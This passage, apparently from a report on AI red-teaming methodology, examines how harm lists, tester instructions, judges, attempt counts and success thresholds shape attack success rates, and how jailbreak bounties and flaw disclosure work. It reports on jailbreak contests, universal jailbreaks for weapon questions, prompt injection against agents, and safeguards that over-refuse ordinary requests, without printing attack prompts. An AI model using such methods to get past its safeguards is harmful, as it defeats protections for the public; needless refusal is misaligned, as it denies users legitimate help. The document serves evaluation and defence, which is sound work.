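A long list of harms also has drawbacks. Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* that red-teaming works better when testers look for well-defined flaws, because everyone can then agree that a tester has found one. Their evidence comes partly from the 2023 DEF CON event, where the organisers set 21 challenges and grouped them under the principles of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The credit card challenge alone drew more than 2,000 submissions, and in over a thousand of them the model revealed the hidden number, which everyone would agree is a failure.

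As Friedler and colleagues point out, however, participants couldn't discover a harm that the organisers hadn't already thought of. Some participants felt that the event therefore didn't count as red-teaming.

OpenAI's experience supports the argument for precise definitions. Testers who can show that a new model endorses a bad plan twice as often as the old one are much harder to overrule than testers who say the model feels slightly off, especially when the metrics look good.

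Meta's experience shows the limits of precise standards. Its own were quite precise, and some entries paired an acceptable example with an unacceptable one. Two reviewers using them could probably have agreed on most transcripts and still approved things that appalled almost everyone else. Friedler and colleagues also count getting past a filter for offensive content as a clear outcome, but it is clear mainly because the developer has already decided what the filter should block.

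Testing for more harms also means testing each one less thoroughly. Suppose a team can make 600 attempts and has 20 harms it could test for. Each attempt has an independent 1 in 200 chance of producing the harm it targets. If the team uses every attempt on one harm, it has about a 95% chance of finding it. If it gives each harm 30 attempts, its chance of finding any particular one is only about 14%. The second plan should find more harms overall, nearly three of the 20. But if one of the 20 is help with making a biological weapon, the team will probably miss it.

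Which plan is better depends on how much worse the weapon is than everything else on the list, and whoever allocates the attempts has to judge that. Gillespie and colleagues complain that many red teams worry more about "ungrounded, existential risks" than about current harms. By calling the risks "ungrounded", they assume that these risks deserve less attention, but a fairly unlikely catastrophe can deserve more testing than a common nuisance. Their complaint that companies make these choices out of public view is stronger.

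A team can also split its effort, for example by making a few attempts at every harm and many at the worst ones, and leaving testers some time to follow their own suspicions. That time is worth little unless someone with the power to act on the testers' reports has agreed beforehand to read them. Friedler and colleagues want organisers to be open about what an exercise can't assess, which would also make a short list of harms less misleading. Members of the public can help write the list too, though the question of who takes part brings its own problems.

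### How the instructions change the count

Two teams with the same harm list can get different results if they instruct their testers differently. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 cases for their 2026 paper on framing, 38 of them exercises with human testers and the rest automated methods. The cases differed widely on all 13 dimensions. Anthropic once told crowdworkers simply to "make the AI behave badly", while other instructions ran to more than 500 words. Some instructions never explained what would count as harmful, while others gave criteria for each category. Testers had between 30 minutes and two weeks. Some teams published their instructions in full, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and some reported red-teaming a model but did not describe the instructions.

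Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment to measure how much such differences matter. They took five sets of instructions for human testers, written by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to target harm to people's autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm, at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific added instructions for making a particular poison.

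The researchers combined five templates, three harms and three levels of detail into 45 sets of instructions. For each set, an attacking model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 prompts, which an existing automated method refined against five target models. That made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable responses. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response on a ten-point scale, and the researchers counted a score of six or more as a failure of the target.

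Averaged over the three harms, both the broadest and the most specific descriptions had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the middle level. The separate results are less tidy:

| Harm | Broadest | Middle | Most specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

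The recovery in ASR under the most specific descriptions comes entirely from psychological harm. For physical harm and autonomy, the ASR fell as the description became more specific. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm makes a well-guarded model refuse, while a narrow target in the autonomy domain gives the attacker fewer things to try. GLM-5.2, one of the newer models tested, failed in 13.9% of attacks under the broadest description of physical harm and in only about 5% under the two narrower ones. A client who named only the most dangerous outcome could therefore underestimate how often a model fails on physical harm as a whole.

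Instruction length had the strongest statistical effect. ASR was 18.0% for short instructions, 14.9% for medium ones and 19.2% for long ones. It was higher when instructions included worked examples (21.7%, compared with 14.4% without) and lower when they explicitly defined the harm (15.1%, compared with 18.7% without).

The result for definitions counts against precise harm lists, but it's the weakest of the four, with a p-value of 0.042. The researchers controlled which harm the instructions named and how specifically, but they only recorded whether each template had examples or definitions. Judging by the averages, about two of the five templates had examples and about two had definitions, so each comparison is roughly between two organisations' instructions and three others'. Those instructions differ in many other ways, and any of those differences could explain part of the gap.

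The effects were moderate. A typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of a failure by a factor of about 1.24, while a typical change of target model shifted them by about 1.31. These shifts would raise an attack success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21% respectively. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model. With only three harms and five models, neither estimate can be very precise. The four properties of the instructions together explained about 6% of the variation in whether attacks succeeded, and adding the harm, the template and the target model brought this to about 10%. Most of the variation had other causes, presumably including differences between individual prompts.

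A bigger limitation is that the study used automated attackers instead of people. The researchers repeated the experiment with an unnamed frontier model, first as the attacker and then as a target. The main patterns held, with higher attack success rates when it attacked and lower ones when it was the target, so the findings are less likely to be specific to one small model. But people get bored, ask the organisers to clarify instructions and pursue whatever interests them. The researchers also suspect that a formal definition of harm may trigger a safety refusal in an automated attacker, while a human tester is unlikely to refuse the job after reading it. They call for studies with human participants, and until those are done, the result on definitions is a poor reason to leave definitions out.

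The researchers did not fully control which models they tested. They asked several companies for permission to test closed models, got no response and did not test them. They also relied on a single judge for the main results, and judges can differ a lot in how they apply a definition of harm.

A higher attack success rate (ASR) may not mean a better search, either. Testers who see a worked example may succeed often by copying it a hundred times, yet find only one fault, while testers without an example may fail more often but find several. Feffer and colleagues treat the ASR as a rough guide to where an approach elicits harm, and their figures combine failures of very different severity. Someone commissioning a test should ask how many distinct problems the testers found as well as how often they succeeded.

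Even on a cautious reading, the experiment suggests that a developer could lower its own score somewhat through the instructions it gives testers. It could write instructions of medium length, define each harm carefully and leave out examples, and each choice would look responsible. A developer could also make these choices in good faith, without realizing that they made its model look better than a competitor's. Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an attack success rate (ASR) without the instructions behind it, and they want teams to publish both. If the exact wording could help an attacker, they suggest describing the instructions along the 13 dimensions instead, so that readers at least know whether testers had definitions or examples and how much time they were given.

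## Scoring the outputs

When the testers have finished, somebody has to turn their transcripts into a result. Usually this is an attack success rate (ASR), which appears in 66 of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed. The formula is simple:

ASR = attempts that the judge labels as failures ÷ all attempts counted

Besides setting the scoring rule, someone has to decide which attempts to count and how to treat repeated attempts. A developer that tests its own model makes all of these decisions, and any of them can change the reported failure rate by more than the difference between two competing models.

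### Which attempts go into the count

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes safeguards that Anthropic built to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are separate models that screen what users write and what Claude replies. Paid testers attacked the safeguards, and the researchers later ran a random tenth of the testers' prompts against several versions of Claude.

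A version with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of these prompts. The researchers think testers had reworded the questions so heavily to get past the safeguards that many no longer asked for anything harmful. Ordinary safety training reduced the rate to about 14%, and adding the safeguards reduced it to 0.5%. That is still a large improvement, but a reader who sees only "0.5%" will probably assume an unprotected model would have scored close to 100%.

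In a separate automated test, the same researchers removed every prompt that couldn't get a harmful answer from an unprotected model. A safety-trained Claude without the extra safeguards then failed on 86% of the remaining prompts. The two tests also differed in model version, topic and grading, so 14% and 86% aren't directly comparable, but the filtering probably explains much of the gap. Because filtering tends to raise the failure rate, it suits a researcher promoting a new attack better than a developer who wants a low rate.

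Some test prompts aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reread 160 supposedly forbidden prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, the researchers judged that a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven and clearly wouldn't in two. A model that answered all ten could be given a 100% failure rate even though only one answer clearly broke the policy.

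### One attempt or fifty

Because a chatbot's answers vary, testers often send the same prompt more than once. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. When p is 1% and k is 50, that is about 60.5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 39.5%. A developer could report an attack success rate of 1% and a critic could report 39.5% for the same model, and both would be correct, because the first figure is for one attempt and the second is for 50.

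The lower figure is the share of attempts that succeeded, while the higher one is the share of goals (harmful requests) that the testers got the model to fulfil at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published ASRs usually measure goals, despite the name, and that papers often don't explain how they calculated the rate.

For a customer who asks a question once and acts on the reply, the useful figure is the chance of failure on one attempt. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can keep trying, so the chance of at least one failure in 50 attempts is closer to their chance of getting them. That figure may still be too high, because the attacker also has to work out which of the 50 replies is correct.

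The success rate over many attempts can be calculated from the single-attempt rate only if the attempts are independent and equally likely to work. In February 2026 Anthropic published success rates for hidden-instruction attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, when the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt without safeguards had had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would have been about 98% after only 20. Presumably some attacks work quickly and others hardly ever do. In a restricted coding environment, the same kind of attack failed all 200 times, so developers need to report where the model was working as well as the number of attempts.

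### Eight judges, the same replies

Few of the papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed gave their own definition of harm, so the method used to judge the outputs often determines what counts as a failure. Of these papers, 39 used ready-made classifiers, 35 used language models, 14 used lists of refusal phrases and 13 used people, with some combining these methods.

To test how much the choice of judge matters, Wan and colleagues had different judges score the same replies. They sent 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a popular dataset, to two of Meta's open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They used GCG, an automated attack that adds computer-generated text to a request. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 replies by hand, and eight automated judges also scored them.

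The simplest judge looks for 37 refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", and counts any reply without one as a failure. Three other judges are classifiers, and the remaining four use GPT-4o with prompts from earlier papers on how to judge a reply. In the table, a "miss" is a reply that the researcher counted as a failure and the judge didn't, and a "false alarm" is the reverse.

| Judge | Llama 2 ASR | Llama 3 ASR | Misses | False alarms |
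|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
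| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The rates run from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, or 89%, but 918 of those were replies that none of them flagged. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 failures the researcher found. With so few failures, a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the researcher 95% of the time and missed every failure. A developer who advertises a judge as "95% accurate" should therefore also say how many real failures it catches.

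Changing the cutoff had as large an effect as changing the judge. One prompt has GPT-4o rate harm from 1 to 5. If a rating of 3 or more counts as a failure, the ASR across both models is 4.6%. If only a 5 counts, as in some published work, it falls to 1.3%. Another prompt produces scores from 0 to 10, and moving the cutoff there made little difference because most scores were at the two ends. The rates in Feffer and colleagues' experiment on tester instructions also depend on a cutoff.

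Two judges ranked the models in opposite order. The HarmBench classifier found failures in 4.4% of Llama 2's replies and 1.9% of Llama 3's, while OpenAI Moderation found them in 3.5% of Llama 2's and 7.7% of Llama 3's. The OpenAI Moderation difference remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.03). The HarmBench difference was significant only before the correction (also p = 0.03). The researcher's own labels showed no significant difference between the models (p = 0.66), and the other six judges put them within one percentage point of each other.

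The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 failures that the researcher found in Llama 3, and 14 of those involved misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the researcher didn't count, and the phrase list classified 32 of them as refusals. Most were answers to requests about bombs or weapons. The tool scores the reply without the request, and it apparently flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Flagging those refusals was plainly an error, so the reversal is weaker evidence of a disagreement about harm than it first appears.

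The experiment has other limits. Both models are old and small, all the requests were in English and came from one dataset, and GPT-4o is no longer a strong judge. The judge prompts differed in several ways at once, and the prompt for Llama Guard 3 left out its usual list of hazard categories. One person did all the labelling. The human figures are defensible, but another annotator would have produced somewhat different ones. Newer judges should make fewer crude mistakes about refusals, but someone will still have to decide whether a silly fake news story counts as a failure.

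The judges did agree that one attack Wan and colleagues tried, which alters the model itself to suppress refusals, was far more successful than GCG. Its success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher, depending on the judge. Readers can probably trust a gap that large whoever did the judging, but they have much less reason to trust a gap of two or three points between competing products.

### Following the request or causing harm

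Some of the disagreement comes from two different ideas of failure. Wan and colleagues call them "instruction compliance", meaning that the model did what the harmful request asked, and "harmful consequence", meaning that its reply could cause harm.

Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one GPT-4o judge treated it as parody. The model had arguably complied, but the story seems unlikely to fool anyone. In another case, a model said it would explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for sauce. A judge that checks only whether the model refused could count that reply as a failure. The researcher didn't, because it neither followed the request nor helped anyone make a bomb.

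The researcher's written criterion depended on how serious the request was. For weapons or hacking, a reply counted as a failure if it agreed to help and gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news or insults, a reply counted as a failure only if it could plausibly do harm, so obvious jokes didn't count. This seems reasonable, since faulty bomb instructions still show that the safeguard failed, and the next set may be better. But a developer could make a different judgment about which harms deserve caution.

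Compliance is easier to score because the judge doesn't have to know whether the answer is any good. Consequence is closer to what a regulator or the public cares about, but scoring it takes expertise. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. A client who commissions a test for chemical weapons therefore needs to ask whether anyone involved in the scoring knows chemistry.

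Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state how they define failure, check the judge against a small sample labelled by people, and publish the judge's prompt, version and cutoff. They also suggest using more than one judge when comparing models, which takes little extra work once the transcripts exist.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of ASRs don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack makes a system fail, which nobody can observe directly. In their account, two ASRs are comparable if they meet two conditions.

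The first, "conceptual coherence," requires the probabilities behind the two rates to be of the same kind. The paper likens a breach to a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Patients on the new drug might well do better, but nobody could tell from those figures.

Their main example is a 2023 paper that compared a new attack with GCG on a version of Llama 2. The new attack had an attack success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG. For each harmful prompt, however, the researchers collected 392 replies with the new attack (eight at each of 49 settings) and submitted the most promising one to the judge. They collected only one reply with GCG. A prompt with a 1% chance of working on each attempt would work at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time.

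Chouldechova and colleagues then sent Llama 2 a set of 160 harmful prompts, unaltered, 50 times each, with the randomness setting turned up. At least one reply counted as a failure for 83% of the prompts. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks that also allowed about 50 tries, the best one scored 88% on the same model, and many scored below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so this doesn't prove that the jailbreaks were useless, but anyone who presents a new attack should first show that it works better than repeating the original prompt.

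The second condition is "measurement validity", which requires each ASR to be an accurate measure of the probability behind it. An inaccurate judge can break this condition even if the researchers use it for both systems. The rate that a judge will report on average is:

expected ASR = (share of real failures caught × true failure rate) + (share of acceptable replies wrongly flagged × (1 − true failure rate))

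Suppose two systems each really fail in 50 of 100 attempts. On the first, the judge catches 38 of the failures and wrongly flags 8 of the other replies, so the ASR is 46%. On the second, it catches 45 and wrongly flags 15, so the ASR is 60%. The systems are equally safe, and the judge is right about 80 of 100 replies in both cases, but the second system looks much worse. The paper uses an example with the same totals to argue that researchers should report a judge's errors separately for each system.

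Switching judges can raise one model's attack success rate (ASR) and lower another's. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreaking study in which a rule-based judge gave ASRs of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. A buyer who wanted the lower ASR would have chosen Haiku under the first judge and Sonnet under the second.

All six researchers behind the argument work for Microsoft, and any company that comes out badly in a comparison would find the argument convenient, but the arithmetic still holds. A better objection is that the standard is expensive, since someone has to label a sample of replies from every system, and impossible to meet where experts disagree about what counts as harm. Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply it to red-teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour, where a single transcript of a chatbot giving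 out a customer's password needs no error rate.

### Counting only a complete success

A developer can also set the threshold across several questions. In a week-long challenge in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude protected by its new safeguards. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automated grader decided whether each answer was detailed enough to pass. Anthropic describes the challenge in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page with the same title as the paper.

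Anthropic was looking for a "universal jailbreak", meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight questions. The result depends heavily on that word:

| Failure criterion | Participants who met it | Share of the 13,960 who tried |
|---|---|---|
| At least one question passed | 339 | 2.4% |
| All eight questions passed | 4 | 0.03% |
| All eight passed with a method that Anthropic ruled universal | 1 | 0.007% |

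Anthropic's main finding was that one of the four winning methods was a universal jailbreak. It judged a second method borderline, partly because the participant had fed in pieces of the answer to the last question. It found that the other two didn't meet the contest's guidelines for a universal method, although both participants had obtained all eight answers. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

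Anthropic reports in the main text of the results that 339 "jailbreakers" took part, and explains in a footnote that it counted only people who had passed at least one question. About 1.2% of the 339 passed all eight, roughly 40 times the share among everyone who tried. Anthropic sensibly wanted to leave out people with no experience of jailbreaking, but nobody could use the smaller group to work out how often people fail to get any answer.

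The grader was a Claude model that compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. Anthropic also regraded the answers of two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth.

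There is a good argument for the high threshold. Sharma and colleagues were worried about people without expertise who want to make a weapon. Such people need detailed help with most steps of a long process and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. If a jailbreak has an independent 60% chance of getting a usable answer at each of ten steps, its chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. If every partial answer counted equally, a developer might spend its effort on leaks that help nobody and neglect the method that would help someone through the whole process.

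The argument against requiring a jailbreak to work on every question is that partial success can be dangerous too. When Anthropic announced the results of an earlier, invitation-only contest with the same kind of threshold, the software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps in the protection. Someone who already knows nine of ten steps needs only one answer. Attackers can also use different methods for different questions.

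The headline result of that earlier contest leaves out partial successes. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 people took an active part, and none of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. But nine reports answered more than six when an answer needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's. When the researchers required similar detail, no report answered more than five. They also combined each tester's reports, which partly addresses the point about mixing methods, and the best tester answered six questions at the stricter standard. They didn't combine answers from different testers, though a group of attackers might.

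The published paper includes all these partial results, but Sharma and colleagues believe that testers often exploited weaknesses in the grading, so many answers with fairly high scores were much less useful than the scores suggested. Readers have to take some of this on trust, because the same company built the safeguards and the grading scheme.

One report at first appeared to succeed on all ten questions. The researchers traced it to a software error that let testers receive some text after the safeguards had flagged it. They attributed this to how they had deployed the safeguards, not to the safeguards themselves, and left their headline result unchanged. That is fair if the aim is to find out how good the safeguards are, but the cause makes no difference to someone who wants to know whether the whole system can leak.

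The number of questions also affects how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak. OpenAI has run similar contests on biological risks. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that answered all ten questions, and $10,000 for doing so with several prompts. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set five questions and offered $25,000, later raised to $50,000, for one prompt that answered them all. It had no fixed prize for using several prompts, only smaller awards for "partial wins" at OpenAI's discretion. If a prompt has a 60% chance of answering each question, its chance of answering all five is about 7.8%, or 13 times its chance of answering all ten. Real questions aren't independent or equally hard, so the true difference could be much smaller, but "no universal jailbreak" can't mean quite the same thing in both contests.

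A threshold in the middle keeps more information. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) count an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. In tests of the newest version of its safeguards, Anthropic found one such vulnerability in 198,000 attempts and no universal jailbreak. It also reports the result as 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, which is equally accurate but makes the problem sound smallest.

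Rates based on so few events are also unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to an older system and two in 226,000 queries to a newer one. The newer system's rate is less than half the older one's. But if both systems had been equally vulnerable per query, two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities would have fallen in the newer system about a quarter of the time by chance.

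The paper reports that no single jailbreak in the bounty programme got an intermediate version of the system to answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would. A footnote adds that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The programme's result was accurate about what its participants found, but it didn't show that the system had no universal jailbreaks.

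In June 2026 the distinction between partial and universal jailbreaks became a political matter. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and extracted information useful for cyberattacks. The government then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic called the jailbreak "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

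Anthropic's description may have been accurate but not addressed the government's concern, since even a narrow jailbreak can be serious if it covers a dangerous subject. The government's letter gave no details, so it's unclear what threshold, if any, officials applied. Anthropic later proposed a way to grade jailbreaks by severity and acknowledged that developers and governments had no agreed framework for doing so.

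Another approach is to measure what an attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A price is easier to relate to a threat model than a percentage, because a teenager and a government have different budgets. This approach still needs a failure criterion, because someone has to decide what "reliably" means and which answers would help an attacker.

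### Refusals that nobody counts

A chatbot that refuses every request is useless, but its attack success rate is zero unless the failure criterion counts needless refusals.

Sharma and colleagues report that the system in Anthropic's invitation-only contest refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and they acknowledge that this made it impractical. If the rules had counted refusing a harmless request as a failure, anyone could have won by making ordinary requests, such as asking for help with homework.

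The safeguards improved quickly. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, a later version refused about 19 more than a model without the safeguards, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that wasn't statistically significant. Anthropic says the newest version refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, or one in 2,000. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for chemistry questions, so a chemistry student would probably get more refusals than these averages suggest.

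Researchers rarely measure whether a system remains useful. Of the 76 papers in Wan and colleagues' review, four reported a refusal rate of any kind, and three reported a measure of how useful or truthful the answers were. The omission is reasonable in the many papers that studied attacks and involved no product that had to stay usable. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers can't justify it the same way, because a customer who can't get an answer about a medicine or a blocked bank card may be worse off than one who gets a rude reply.

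Counting needless refusals requires a second set of prompts. Red-teamers spend their time on requests that a model should refuse, so their transcripts contain few that it should have answered. The client has to collect ordinary requests, preferably from the people who will use the system, and decide which ones the model should answer. That decision can be as contestable as deciding what is harmful. A question about the lethal dose of a common painkiller could come from a worried parent or from someone planning to take it.

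## Ruling on disputed reports

After a commissioned test, somebody scores the transcripts. Many people who find faults in AI systems, whether researchers, customers or hobbyists, aren't part of any such test. They can send the developer a flaw report, but the company that answers it is usually the one they are complaining about.

Software companies have been receiving reports like these for about 30 years. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the company privately, and the public hears about the fault only after the company has had time to fix it. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) examined why this works less well for AI and proposed a version in which an outside panel hears appeals.

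### How a report gets closed

A company that receives a report has to decide whether the product and the kind of fault are eligible, whether its engineers can reproduce the fault, and how serious it is. It can close the report at any of these points.

Reproduction is a bigger problem in AI because everyone expects the system to make mistakes. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. A report of one missed message is nearly useless to the company, while a report of an easy way to get any message past the filter is valuable. Many reports fall in between. The company can answer that the failures are within the filter's normal error rate, and often nobody else has the data to check. The finder can also cheat by picking 20 bad answers out of thousands to make a sound system look biased. Some failures are so bad that one is enough, but people have to decide which ones case by case.

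In ordinary software, someone whose report is rejected can go public and hope that embarrassment makes the vendor act. They can also appeal in some cases. MITRE settles disputes about what belongs in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities it manages, and the bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd offer mediation or appeals. But CVE covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, which excludes a chatbot that gives worse advice to one ethnic group. Even security faults in AI can be hard to fit into the catalogue. Skylight Cyber found a way past a malware detector made by Cylance, and CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, published a note about it. The bypass didn't get a CVE entry, although a weakness in a machine-learning system from Proofpoint did.

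Cattell and colleagues want a wider category, the "flaw", which they define as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The company would still rule first on each report. If it rejected one, the finder could appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators, who could see the company's confidential data but not pass it on. Cattell and colleagues expect the finder and the company to settle most reports themselves, leaving the panel with a light workload.

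### What three developers pay for

The largest developers run public bounties that exclude much of what an AI red team looks for. OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has a bounty on HackerOne for faults in its infrastructure and code. Google started a dedicated AI bug bounty programme in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

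| Developer | Outside the public bounty | Where else a report can go |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jailbreaks, and ways round its content policy with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact | Occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risk |
| Anthropic | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations | A separate email address, and invitation-only programmes for universal jailbreaks |
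| Google | Jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues | Google encourages reports but doesn't pay for them under this programme |

A company that excludes an issue from its bounty may still accept reports of it. Google didn't believe a reward programme was the right way to handle these issues, which is reasonable, since paying for each bad answer would attract a great many of them. Anthropic has also made an exception for especially dangerous material. In a May 2025 update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, it invited people who had seen universal jailbreaks for biological threats on public forums to report them.

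The reporting rules keep changing. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) stopped taking new reports through its older disclosure programme and sent finders to the bounty instead. Accounts of Google's rules differ. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI faults and found that Google recognised four categories of prompt attack and accepted three. According to SecurityWeek, Google's October 2025 programme excluded prompt injections altogether. The two accounts may describe different versions of the rules, but a researcher might understandably not know where to report a prompt injection.

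Many of these exclusions rest on a threat model. OpenAI pays for reports that an attacker's text can make a victim's agent (a model that can act on a user's behalf) do something harmful or leak the victim's data. According to Cattell and colleagues, Microsoft's bounty excluded prompt injections unless they exposed another user's privileged information. Both rules depend on whether there is a victim. When a user persuades a chatbot to swear, there isn't one, so the company can reasonably say that the behaviour lies outside its threat model.

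The finder can reply that the victim may be outside the conversation, as when someone extracts instructions for a weapon. A case can also have a victim but no attacker. Meta's chatbot told Thongbue Wongbandue that it was a real woman, and he hadn't tricked it into saying so. A threat model based on attackers has no obvious place for a report of such a case, however good the evidence.

OpenAI may still reward other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition makes sense for a company that wants to spend its bounty money on flaws it can fix. But it favours small faults over deep ones, because many weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix.

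For hijacked agents, OpenAI requires the attack to work at least 50% of the time. Its announcement doesn't specify the number of attempts, which matters for attacks with success rates near 50%. If the tester makes ten attempts and needs five successes, an attack that works 40% of the time will qualify in more than a third of tests, and one that works exactly half the time will fail to qualify about as often. The threshold also has the same weakness as the rule about recurring failures in the bank example, since an attack that falls short of it can still harm many people if the attacker sends it widely.

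OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks that return information anyone can easily find with a search engine. Google's earlier criteria (2023) similarly excluded harmful things that people could already do with other tools. These exclusions are a sensible test of whether the AI has made anything worse, but the company decides what counts as easy to find, and a chatbot can assemble scattered facts that a beginner would never have put together.

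The company also has the final say on rewards and on the researcher's conduct. OpenAI's programme pays up to $7,500, and SecurityWeek reports that the amounts and decisions are at OpenAI's discretion. Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher has acted in good faith. Appealing to the bounty platform might help a researcher whose eligible report was read carelessly, but it presumably won't help with a jailbreak that the programme excludes, because a mediator would be applying the developer's own rules.

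### The 2024 experiment at DEF CON

AI Village, the group behind DEF CON's AI events, tried Cattell and colleagues' scheme in August 2024 at an event called Generative Red Team 2. The previous year's participants had looked for individual bad answers from several models. This time, participants wrote reports on one system, OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), with another Ai2 model, WildGuard, filtering harmful requests and replies.

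The failure criterion came from the model card, the developer's published description of what a model is for and how well it performs. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) explains that a flaw was behaviour that significantly violated the card, and that testers had to show their prompts were statistically likely to produce it. One claim on the card was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups, so a single toxic answer would not contradict it.

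If the model's true refusal rate is exactly 95%, a fair sample of 20 questions will produce four or more failures to refuse less than 2% of the time, so a tester who gets four has a decent case against that figure. But if all 495 participants had run that test, about eight would have got four or more failures by luck, so somebody still has to rerun the prompts. The event's software helped by recording every prompt and reply, so testers couldn't quietly drop the ones the model had handled well.

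Under AI Village's *Rubric*, judges graded whether a report showed a violation, whether a published evaluation already covered the behaviour, and whether the data supported the argument. The ideal report found a violation in an area that no evaluation had covered. Testers who contradicted an existing evaluation faced a higher standard of proof, which is statistically defensible but favours the developer's own tests.

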